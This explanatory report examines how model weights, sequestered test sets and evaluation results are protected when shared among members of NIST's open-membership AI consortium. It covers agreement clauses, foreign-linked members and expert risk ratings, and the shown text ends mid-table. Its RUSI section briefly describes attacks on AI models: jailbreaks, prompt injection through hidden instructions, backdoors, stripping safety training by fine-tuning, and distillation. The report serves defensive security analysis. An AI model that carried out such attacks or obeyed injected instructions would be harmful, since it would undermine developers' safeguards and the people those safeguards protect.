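# Securing Shared Access to AI Models in Open-Membership Government Evaluation Consortia

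## What these consortia are and what their members share

An open-membership AI evaluation consortium is a government-run research group that any organization meeting general criteria may apply to join. Its members develop ways to test what an AI model can do, how often it fails, and whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. They contribute expertise and may also contribute models and data. A company that joins may work beside competitors, universities, advocacy groups and foreign firms, some of which would benefit considerably from a closer look at its technology.

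The main example is the NIST AI Consortium, run by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. More than 280 organizations had joined before NIST reopened the consortium to applicants in May 2026.

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST set up the group in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, three days after President Biden's executive order on AI. The founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), opened membership to any organization able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST's plans included benchmarks for harmful capabilities, shared testing environments and guidance on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by January 15, 2024, according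 to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It announced the consortium's launch the following month, with more than 200 members.

The members varied widely. NIST's inaugural member list (2024) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Bank of America, Northrop Grumman, the New York Public Library, Queer in AI and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. A large bank or defense contractor has a security department and long experience protecting other people's confidential information, while a small nonprofit may have neither.

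FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that public news of the group then stopped for some time. On May 29, 2026, NIST gave the consortium its present name, shifted its emphasis toward measurement, innovation and the adoption of US-developed AI, and called for new members. The new name omits the word "safety", which had been removed a year earlier from the name of NIST's own testing center, the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026, NIST had again reworded its application page, which now uses "super intelligence" where the May notice used "artificial intelligence".

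To apply, an organization submits a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other capabilities it would use. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. There is no deadline, and NIST (2026) expects to review new applicants about twice a year. It selects organizations with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Applicants must also pass NIST's screening and sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a US federal laboratory works with an outside organization. Individuals cannot join on their own behalf. The first round drew 600 letters but produced fewer than 300 members. The gap could come from refusals, applicants who never signed, or both.

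NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said that work would resume in earnest that August. Six task groups share the work. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for AI testing that then go to private-sector standards bodies. Another builds a tool kit for annotating AI risks, for use in ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. A group on evaluation and measurement methods collects gaps and open questions in the science of testing, and a group on documentation cards produces templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests. The BENGAL group (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. It aims to make language models fit for intelligence analysis. The Chemical and Biological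 Security group, which NIST is restarting from the consortium's earlier period, exchanges approaches to measuring AI in those fields.

Much of this work requires no secrets. Templates for describing datasets and draft standards, for example, are meant for publication. The work of the BENGAL and chemical-biological groups is more likely to involve findings that an attacker could use. NIST has kept the option of treating such work differently. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, any national-security research would take place in separate groups, with extra security requirements and participants chosen at NIST's sole discretion.

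### Models, test sets and results

Members can share three kinds of thing that an outsider might want, and each is valuable for a different reason.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the owner cannot recall the copy. With interface access, the evaluator instead sends questions over a network to a machine that the owner controls, and the owner can log the traffic, limit it or cut it off. A member could contribute a model to the consortium's work as a download, through an interface, or by letting evaluators work on a machine that the member keeps.

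How much a developer risks by contributing a model depends on whether its weights are already public. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and contributing such an open-weight model gives nothing away. NIST's testing center, for instance, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro after its developer had released the weights. Contributing a closed model is riskier because a stolen copy would save a rival laboratory or a foreign state years of work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists weights, architecture, training data and the computing setup that runs the model as the elements whose loss could undo substantial research investment.

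Test sets lose their value when they are exposed. If developers obtain the questions before a test, they can train a model on the answers, or the questions can end up in training data unnoticed. The score then reflects memory rather than ability. To prevent this, evaluators use sequestered test sets, which are questions or data that they keep from the developers of the models under test. Experts need months to rewrite a leaked test set, and nobody may notice that it needs rewriting. Developers and evaluators also keep collections of adversarial prompts, which are inputs that push a model into misbehaving. An attacker who obtained such a collection could defeat the model's safeguards more easily.

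Evaluation results range from a single score to full transcripts of everything a model wrote during a test. Scores show a competitor where a rival is weak, which is commercially useful but rarely more harmful than that. Transcripts can be much more harmful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that detailed transcripts might contain information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Until the developer fixes a weakness, a transcript that reveals it can serve as instructions for exploiting it.

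Descriptions of a model are valuable too, so the documentation group's task is harder than its name suggests. A sparse model card might list the topics that a developer kept out of the training data, while a fuller one might give the share of data that got past the filters or the exact threshold at which a safety filter blocks a request. Charnock and colleagues find that fuller descriptions help evaluators do better work but would also help competitors and attackers. They add that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. In a consortium, know-how could pass between companies more directly because the companies are themselves members.

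### How deeply an evaluator can reach

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Each level includes everything in the one before it (Brundage et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

| Access level | What the evaluator can do | A test that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Set the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes |
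| Grey-box | Also see some internals, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) | Fine-tune the model on chosen data to see whether a dangerous ability it seemed to lack comes out |
| White-box | See and change all of the model's internals | Look inside the model, while it answers, for signs that it represents its own statement as a lie |

Black-box access is useful, particularly when the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can then see everything they ask the model to do that it is able to do, including things it would normally refuse. But no one can try all possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how skillfully the evaluator chooses them. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular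 trigger sets off.

Fine-tuning avoids part of that problem. Safety training may hide an ability without removing it, and if a short round of further training brings the ability back, the black-box test underestimated the model. Grey-box evaluators may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. They can then read the odds directly instead of asking the same question a thousand times and counting the answers. Log-probabilities make the test more precise, but they can also reveal details of the model's size and design to outsiders.

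White-box evaluators work with activations, the values a model computes inside its layers, and with gradients, which show how the output would shift if the numbers inside the model changed. They can search the activations for patterns associated with lying, or alter them mid-answer to provoke behavior that questions had not drawn out. Charnock and colleagues judge that this level of access gives the most accurate evaluations but also carries the most risk, because activations and gradients give an evaluator more information for reconstructing the model.

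Two evaluators could both report "white-box" access when only one of them has a copy of the model, and that difference matters more for security than the access level itself. Brundage and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues both count the weights among the things a white-box evaluator can reach. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements in which the evaluator runs white-box tests through an interface, or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For anyone judging a sharing arrangement, where the weights are stored is therefore a separate question from how deep the tests go.

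Most outsiders get much less access than this. Brundage and colleagues found that third parties are often limited to black-box queries and depend on the developer's discretion for access. The exceptions they cite include testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

### The consortium and the closed testing agreements

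That American center is easy to confuse with the consortium. It is part of NIST and was first called the AI Safety Institute, then, from June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models, the most capable of their day, under voluntary agreements that it negotiates with each company separately. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

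The consortium's 280 organizations were not present for any of that. Under these agreements, a company deals with the center and with evaluators from elsewhere in the government, and other companies do not take part. Consortium members sign a CRADA, whereas a spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements as updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A CRADA does not by itself show that an organization is working through the consortium, because the center has also signed a separate one with a nonprofit, OpenMined.

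Press accounts have often confused the consortium with the center, and the official material made that easy to do. At its launch the consortium belonged to the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department promoted it as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* accordingly reported that more than 200 leading firms were set to "test and evaluate models". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also all joined the consortium and have agreements with the center, which adds to the confusion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, distinguished the two in its report on the 2026 relaunch and identified the center as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models.

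It is not publicly known whether any member has ever contributed an unreleased frontier model to the open consortium. NIST wrote in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent", yet when the group reemerged in May 2026, FedScoop found no public records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Only members receive the complete list of current activities, and NIST restricts what they may say about the consortium in public, so the lack of public records is weak evidence either way. Such a contribution seems unlikely because a company that can show an unreleased model to the center in private has little obvious reason to show it to the whole consortium, but this is a guess about incentives. The center's private work has also become harder to follow. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing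 its research.

### What makes a member foreign-linked

A member is foreign-linked if foreign owners, staff or governments could gain access to the consortium's material through it. The clearest case is a foreign company, and the inaugural members included Cohere of Canada, BP of Britain and Canva of Australia. They also included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. US subsidiaries of foreign parents are less obvious cases. Hitachi Vantara Federal belongs to a Japanese group, and BSI Group America belongs to the British standards body. US universities such as Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland employ many researchers from abroad in their laboratories. A foreign government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would also be foreign-linked, but none appears among the inaugural members.

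NIST has welcomed foreign participants since the launch in 2024. MeriTalk's *White House Launches First Ever AI Safety Consortium* reported that the plan then was to work with organizations from "like-minded nations". NIST's July 2026 guidance encourages organizations outside the United States to apply, subject to the same screening as everyone else, and names no eligible or excluded countries.

Some of these links are easier to spot than others. The application form has a field for organizations based outside the United States, which would identify BP but not Hitachi Vantara Federal, which is formally an American company, or a foreign doctoral student on a Maryland project team. Questions about parent companies and staff would have to come later, during screening.

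In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licenses to make its two strongest models available to foreigners, wherever they were. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off, according to the University of Surrey. The requirement applied according to nationality, not the employer's location, so on its face it covered a foreign researcher in an American university laboratory as well as a company in London.

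## What the membership agreements require

Members of the NIST AI Consortium normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST, though NIST may admit an organization that cannot legally sign one under a separate agreement. Each CRADA is between NIST and one member, so a company that contributes a model depends largely on NIST to enforce the other members' agreements. NIST wrote the consortium's CRADA template in 2023 and began amending it in 2026. The amended text does not appear to be public, and NIST gives its template only to qualifying applicants.

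The closest public substitute for the AI consortium's agreement is a sample agreement that NIST prepared in 2026 for a food-testing consortium, which NIST announced two days before it reopened the AI consortium. NIST reuses its contract language, even though testing food has little in common with testing frontier models. The statement food members may publish about their membership closely matches the one for AI members, apart from the names and the purpose. The food agreement is a reasonable guide to how NIST drafts these contracts now, though the AI members may have signed something different.

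### The 2023 template

Nine provisions of the 2023 template affect who can reach a contributed model, a test set or a set of results.

| Provision | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Appendix A | Members certify their own foreign ownership and report any change within 30 days |
| 4.2 | NIST withholds a member's proprietary information from non-federal members |
| 4.5 | Results stay among the members until publication, and every member gets 30 days to review them first |
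| 4.6 | Testing models for national-security purposes falls outside the agreement |
| 5.2 | NIST may let other members use what a member contributes |
| 5.3 | Members may not reverse engineer contributions |
| 6.3 | NIST may end the agreement if foreign control of a member changes |
| 7.1 | The agreement overrides the contributor's own license terms |
| 7.6 | Members must obey US export-control law |

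Under Appendix A, members report their own foreign ownership to NIST. NIST's food agreement has them do this with check boxes. A member ticks one box if it is incorporated in the United States and another if no foreign company or government controls it. It uses other boxes to name any foreign government that owns part of it or any foreign parent company that controls it. The agreement does not define control, so a foreign firm with a quarter of the shares and a board seat might go unmentioned, even though it could learn a good deal about the member's work. NIST can expel a member for a false certificate, but this power does not help it detect one.

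A member bought by a foreign company also has 30 days to report the sale, and it keeps its access in the meantime. NIST may then end the agreement but does not have to. Under the food agreement, NIST can do so immediately, including when control passes from one foreign owner to another, whereas an ordinary termination requires 30 days' notice.

Who can use a closed model depends largely on whether the developer supplies it as proprietary information or as a contribution. Clause 4.2 keeps proprietary information from competitors. Only federal members could receive it, and NIST's member list from October 2026 has one, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If the model is a contribution, clause 5.2 lets NIST open it to other members. The comparable clause in NIST's food agreement limits that use to the consortium's own research but lets NIST decide which members need it. NIST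 may also share contributions with outside contractors working on the project, and it accepts no responsibility for their conduct. A developer that wants a say in who uses its model would do better to settle that before contributing it.

Clause 7.1 matters more for AI than for most laboratory equipment. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid distillation, in which a customer trains a competing model on the answers of the developer's model. If the CRADA overrides those terms, the developer has to rely on the ban on reverse engineering, which fits distillation poorly. Reverse engineering ordinarily means taking a product apart to find out how it works. A member that trains its own model on the answers to a hundred thousand questions has not taken anything apart, though its model may gain many of the same abilities. The developer could also argue, perhaps more persuasively, that such training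 has nothing to do with the consortium's research.

Read literally, the ban could also hinder legitimate testing. The food agreement forbids members to modify or reverse engineer one another's contributions unless the agreement explicitly allows it. Fine-tuning a model modifies it, and white-box evaluation often does too. If the AI agreement uses the same wording, its research plan would have to explicitly permit those tests.

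Draft results are shared the most widely. Clause 4.5 keeps them inside the consortium until publication but gives every member 30 days to review them first. The food agreement has a similar review so that members can check that a draft does not reveal proprietary information. This is sensible for measurements of vitamins in breakfast cereal, but a draft from an AI evaluation might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and the review would reveal it to every bank, university and rival laboratory in the group. NIST also gives each food member a code so that readers of the published results cannot tell which laboratory did badly. Disguising a model would be harder, because people who use it often may recognize its way of answering.

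Clause 4.6 excludes national-security testing of models, which removes some of the most sensitive work. It is less clear where that category begins. Members of the chemical and biological group can presumably compare ways of measuring whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but running those measurements on a powerful model looks more like the excluded testing. Researchers usually have to try a method on some model to know whether it works, so the group could soon run into the exclusion.

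Export-control law covers sharing technology with foreign nationals as well as shipping it abroad. Under the food agreement, a member must obtain any license the government requires before it passes technical data or software to a foreign national, including one of its own employees. Such a duty can arise suddenly, as it did in June 2026, when a license demand led Anthropic to switch off two models. A member that had been complying could need a license the next day for an engineer who has worked on the project for a year.

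None of the nine provisions sets a technical security standard for the computers that hold a contributed model, or requires a member to log who opens the model or to report a breach. NIST's 14-page food agreement imposes none of these three duties, all of which apply to defense contractors that handle sensitive government information. Its main security rule for members is that their staff must follow NIST's security and access rules while on NIST premises. A member could keep another company's model on a poorly protected server, lose it to an intruder and tell no one, without breaking any specific security rule in the agreement.

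The contributor would also bear most of the loss. Under the food agreement, the government accepts no responsibility for damage to members' property, and neither NIST nor the member can recover lost profits from the other. A food company might risk an instrument or a batch of samples, while an AI developer could risk a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### What NIST added in 2026

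The May 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, kept both the open membership and the CRADA. NIST's July FAQ added most of the new detail on who may take part. NIST now encourages foreign organizations to apply, and it screens them the same way as domestic ones before inviting them to sign. It describes the screening only as following its "internal processes and procedures", so applicants cannot tell what would disqualify them, and other members cannot tell whether NIST checks anyone again after admission.

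Each organization must name in its CRADA everyone who contributes, including people who help only informally or temporarily and those who assist with the research without ever dealing with NIST or another member. A new person cannot start until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment naming them. If members follow this rule, NIST knows who is supposed to have access, and it can refuse to add someone.

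NIST may not learn much about the people on a member's team. On the form in NIST's food agreement, the member gives each person's legal name and email address and states whether everyone on the team is a full-time employee. If someone is not, the member must give that person's affiliation, and NIST's technology-partnerships office consults its lawyers. The form does not cover nationality. Export law can depend on nationality, so a member with foreign staff would have to notice any export problem itself unless the AI version of the form requires more information.

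Letters of interest should contain no proprietary information, and NIST will not treat anything in them as proprietary. A developer that described an unreleased model in its letter would have no promise of confidentiality. Members may describe their role publicly only in wording that NIST supplies, and they must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance.

NIST put off deciding the extra security requirements for its separate national-security groups until after the consortium's launch, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the May notice. This makes the rules for the groups most likely to handle dangerous findings the hardest for outsiders to judge.

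Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to accept the new terms. The Federal Register notice said that members "may be asked" to sign amendments, while NIST's own announcement said that they must. By late July, NIST had sent drafts to all original members whose agreements were still active.

The membership seems to have shrunk since then. NIST counted more than 280 organizations in May, but its October 20 list has about 190 entries. BP and Bank of America, both inaugural members, are missing from it. Some organizations may have refused the amendment or failed to sign it in time, and others may have let their agreements lapse earlier, but the list doesn't include reasons. It still has many foreign-linked members, including Infosys of India, TELUS of Canada, the University of Genoa, a research institute at Queen Mary University of London, and two Swiss companies, LatticeFlow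 and Modulos.

### How NIST vets organizations and foreign researchers

NIST has published a detailed method for reviewing foreign involvement in research, but has not said that the consortium's screeners use it. The current version, *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025), replaces one from August 2023. It advises government agencies, universities and companies on five kinds of activity: appointing visiting researchers, traveling abroad, collaborating with foreign partners, supplying products or services to foreigners, and awarding outside funding. A foreign company's application to join the consortium would fit most naturally under collaboration.

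Strouse and colleagues suggest having a small team review each case. A scientist would lead the team and judge whether the proposed work is credible and worth doing. Specialists in international affairs, export control, information security and counterintelligence would look for problems in their own fields. The team would meet at least every two weeks, and the leader would decide after hearing its recommendations. Staff could appeal a refusal to senior management.

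The 2025 revision added a matrix for rating the risk of a case, with worked examples of high and medium ratings. The matrix draws on technology readiness levels, a standard scale of how close an invention is to practical use. The framework also includes a template for a technology control plan, a document that typically sets out who may access a controlled technology and how to keep others from accessing it. The consortium clauses described above contain nothing so specific. NIST could ask for such a plan before letting members share a closed model, but it has not said whether it does.

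The reviewers rely heavily on public sources. NIST's checklist for applying the framework to funding applications combines open-source research with information that the applicant provides. This should turn up a declared foreign parent company or a professor's second post at a foreign university, but it is much less likely to expose a hidden investor. Strouse and colleagues call the process a security review rather than an investigation, and note that background investigations for access to federal buildings and systems can supplement it. But a member's employee who joins the consortium's calls from an office in Toronto may never need that access, and so may never have a background investigation.

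Strouse and colleagues name China, Russia and Iran as the most capable actors in economic espionage. But they recommend deciding case by case, because they also weigh the benefits of foreign collaboration and warn that heavy restrictions can weaken American research. They want the method for making these decisions to be transparent to staff and robust enough for an outside auditor to examine.

NIST soon tightened its rules for foreign researchers in its own laboratories. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported in February that NIST was limiting international graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years, and that senior officials would review these researchers' laboratory access agreements. Until then, students could stay for their whole PhD, and postdocs often stayed as long as their projects needed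 them.

According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), the director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on February 4. The time limit included time that researchers had already spent at NIST. Staff had heard that reviews would begin in late March with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Reviews of people from medium-risk countries would follow in the fall, and those of people from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand at the end of the year. Scientists understood that the limit also applied to US permanent residents.

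Much of this came from anonymous employees, and several details may have been wrong or provisional. Scientists told Physics Today that they had seen nothing in writing. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that NIST stop until Congress could consider whether the changes were necessary. In its first public statement, reported by Boulder Reporting Lab, NIST said the policy was meant to safeguard American science. In late February, managers told staff that the decisions were not final. Boulder Reporting Lab later reported that NIST had stopped changing researchers' contracts but had not restored the end dates it had already moved.

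The reported limit applied to people who worked at NIST and did not obviously cover employees of consortium members. An Italian doctoral student could lose a place in a NIST laboratory after three years, while colleagues at the University of Genoa stayed in the consortium for as long as their university remained a member. The difference may be justified, because a student in a laboratory can get access to equipment and unpublished work that a consortium member never sees. But the limit depends on citizenship and time at NIST rather than on how sensitive the work is, so a student who calibrates thermometers would face the same limit as one who studies weaknesses in AI models.

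### An invented case

Tallgrass Evaluation is a fictional company incorporated in Ohio and wholly owned by a South Korean parent company. It joins the consortium and asks for a closed model that another member contributed, a sequestered test set that NIST keeps, and the draft results of a test on that model. This case applies the 2023 clauses and fills gaps from the food agreement, but the exact wording of the amended AI agreement could change some of the answers below.

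Having a Korean parent company does not bar Tallgrass from joining. Tallgrass has an American address, so it leaves the application form's field for organizations based abroad blank. NIST's screeners may find the parent in public records, but even if they don't, Tallgrass must declare it in Appendix A. Tallgrass also names the five people on its team. One is a Korean engineer on loan from the parent. She is not a full-time employee of Tallgrass, so NIST consults its lawyers about her place on the list.

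Under clause 5.2, NIST then decides whether Tallgrass needs the model, though the developer may object. If the developer offered the model through an interface, it can still log Tallgrass's queries and close the account. If it supplied the weights as a download, Tallgrass receives a copy that nobody can reliably take back. In both cases, Tallgrass must not reverse engineer the model, and the CRADA overrides the developer's usual terms of use. If the model needs an export license for Korean nationals, Tallgrass must obtain one before the engineer on loan can use it. Her four colleagues can start work if they are US citizens.

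Tallgrass has a weaker claim to the test set. Under NIST's food agreement, NIST chooses whether to give members its own materials, and members may not pass them to anyone else, including other members. NIST sometimes sends out blinded samples, which laboratories measure without knowing the correct values. It could likewise send the questions from an AI test and keep the answers, but a company that has the questions can often work out the answers and train a model on them. NIST would be wiser to withhold the questions too, and nothing in the food agreement would stop it. If another member owned the test set and had supplied it as proprietary information, clause 4.2 would require NIST to withhold it.

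Draft results are the easiest material for Tallgrass to get. As a member, it has 30 days to review them before publication, and clause 4.5 does not require it to show that it needs them. It is not allowed to pass them to its parent, which is a separate company and has not joined. But if the parent runs Tallgrass's email from Seoul, the parent's system administrators could open the draft. Tallgrass would not have to name them as participants because they do not help with the research. None of the nine provisions requires Tallgrass to keep the consortium's files off its parent's servers.

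A year later, the parent sells Tallgrass to a company in another country. Tallgrass reports the sale on the thirtieth day, as Appendix A permits, and NIST ends the agreement the same afternoon. The food agreement would require Tallgrass to return or destroy materials that NIST had supplied, but it has no such rule for the draft results or for another member's contribution that Tallgrass has copied. It also does not make clear whether members must keep unpublished results confidential after membership ends. The new owner might therefore acquire both files along with the company, and the agreement would not give the developer a right to be told.

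### Duties and compliance

These agreements set out members' obligations but contain almost no evidence about whether members meet them. There appears to be no public count of applicants NIST refused, ownership changes members reported late, or agreements NIST ended because of foreign control. The shorter member list could equally reflect strict enforcement of the 2026 amendment or slow paperwork.

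In *Research Security*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how NIST protects its own research, including the information it used to assess prospective foreign researchers and the countermeasures it applied. NIST works with about 2,500 visiting American and foreign researchers a year and asks researchers to disclose possible conflicts of interest. GAO found that NIST had not fully put the federal disclosure requirements into practice because it was waiting for the White House science office to issue guidance in two areas, including standard forms for outside researchers.

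GAO's finding predates the 2026 changes and does not concern the consortium, for which no comparable audit seems to exist. A member that noticed another member mishandling a model could tell NIST, but it could not describe the problem publicly without going beyond the wording NIST allows. The food agreement leaves existing whistleblower protections in place, including those for reports to Congress or an inspector general. If the AI agreement does the same, an employee who reported a lapse to either would keep whatever protection the law already gives.

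## Expert assessments of the risks

Nobody publishes figures on how often outsiders misuse their access to AI models, so governments and developers rely heavily on experts' estimates of the risks. The British think tank RUSI has gathered such estimates for outside testing of closed models, and RAND, an American research institute, has done so for the theft of model weights. Neither was considering a consortium of 280 members, so their work needs some adapting before it can be applied to one.

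### The RUSI taskforce

Hurel and colleagues ran three online workshops for RUSI between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts. Participants included AI engineers, professional evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy researchers, some of them from frontier laboratories. Their May 2026 report sorts the security risks of outside access into seven categories.

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a developer's training methods and data to build a similar model. Model manipulation means planting a backdoor or removing safety controls, after which everyone who uses the model gets the altered version.

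In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that it gets around the model's safety training. The model itself does not change, and the effect ends with the session. Hurel and colleagues put prompt injection in the same category. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read.

Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker, when someone misconfigures a storage folder or sends a file to the wrong address. Credential compromise is the use of an evaluator's stolen login. Access persistence is the exploitation of an account that still works after the project has ended. These last two risks make all the others worse. Weaponization, the use of a model to do real harm, is also rated, and is treated as a possible outcome of the other seven risks.

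They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps considerably, and a low rating means it helps only indirectly. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
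| Queries and answers | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponization, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, exposure |
| Reading internals | Theft, exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponization, credentials | None |
| Changing internals | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponization, persistence | Theft, exposure, credentials | None |
| Configuration | None | Jailbreak, exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
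| Training data | Reconstruction, exposure | Manipulation, weaponization, credentials | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, credentials | Manipulation, weaponization |
| Connected tools | Persistence | Jailbreak | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponization, exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access, the ability to change a model's internals, the most dangerous kind of access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can also remove its safety training, and so can an intruder who takes over the evaluator's account. Hurel and colleagues rank queries and evaluation results lowest overall. Configuration has no high ratings, so a simple count would put it even lower. Their overall ranking therefore involves judgment beyond adding up the ratings.

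Evaluation results have one high rating, for accidental exposure. Results can show an attacker which weaknesses testers have found and which defenses held. Hurel and colleagues warn that attackers can use even low-rated access for reconnaissance before a more serious attempt. The NIST consortium's 2023 agreement gives every member 30 days to review draft results, so NIST shares the material most open to accidental exposure more widely than any other.

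### The recommended controls

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. The main ones are below. The secure enclaves mentioned there are areas of hardware-protected memory where code and data can be used while hidden from the machine's operator.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Secure enclaves for weights, systems that block export, watermarked outputs | Session logs, staff screening, access limited to the test | Duty to destroy data afterward |
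| Reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging answers for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated environments for fine-tuning | Time limits on red-teaming | Rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Weaponization | Access tiers based on clearance or task | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |
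| Exposure | Secure enclaves, tools that detect leaving data | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credentials | Hardware security keys, least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access, duty to report breaches |
| Persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Offboarding checklists | End dates, searches for dormant accounts |

The table has no row for model manipulation, although the authors treat write access as the most dangerous kind of access. The closest control is an isolated environment for fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks. A consortium that allowed fine-tuning would have to work out more of its own protections.

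They also divide the work between only developers and evaluators. Developers handle the technical controls, and the two share nearly everything else. A consortium also has a convener, and many members who neither developed nor tested a given model but may still see the results. Somebody has to check that an evaluator in Genoa closed its accounts when its part of the project ended. NIST is the obvious candidate because it holds the contracts with both sides.

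The nine provisions of the consortium's 2023 template include few of these controls. NIST could require more of them for a particular project, and may have done so in the 2026 amendment.

Someone also has to check that written duties are met. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement mattered for compliance. Security gaps were more frequent in industries whose regimes were weak in one or more of these. By that measure, the consortium's weak point appears to be verification.

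AI developers have no common access rules either. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a later commentary, describes access standards as fragmented, with laboratories setting them case by case. A member that contributes a closed model would probably attach its own conditions, which might be quite different from another contributor's.

### Where the RUSI ratings apply

Hurel and colleagues studied only closed models, so their theft ratings mean little for an open-weight model. A sequestered test set or an unpublished weakness would still need protection, however. They considered evaluation companies and independent researchers but excluded government regulators and law enforcement. The consortium does not fit clearly into either the included or the excluded group, because a government body convenes it but private organizations do much of the work.

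That difference probably makes the ratings too low in places. An evaluation company needs developers' trust to win its next contract, whereas a consortium member may compete directly with the developer whose model it is testing and have engineers who could use a good set of the model's answers the same week. Hurel and colleagues rate query access as a medium risk for theft, which seems low for a rival laboratory with a large budget.

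The expert ratings are presented as indicative, and others are invited to revise them. Each pairing of access and risk has a single rating, with no breakdown of how the 39 experts divided. A medium rating could therefore reflect broad agreement or a split between high and low. Many of the examples come from other areas of AI and from ordinary software, such as a flaw in an office assistant and stolen logins for a sales chatbot. They show that an attack can work, but are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen to evaluators.

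Google, which supported the project, develops closed frontier models and joined the consortium at its launch, so it has a direct interest in how much access outsiders get. Because the report argues for both wider access and tighter security, it is hard to tell which way the funding might have pushed the ratings, if at all.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) examined the narrower question of what it would take to stop someone from stealing a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 methods of attack, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

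RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five matching security levels. An organization at level 3, for example, should be able to stop attackers in the first three classes.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
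| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with inside access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
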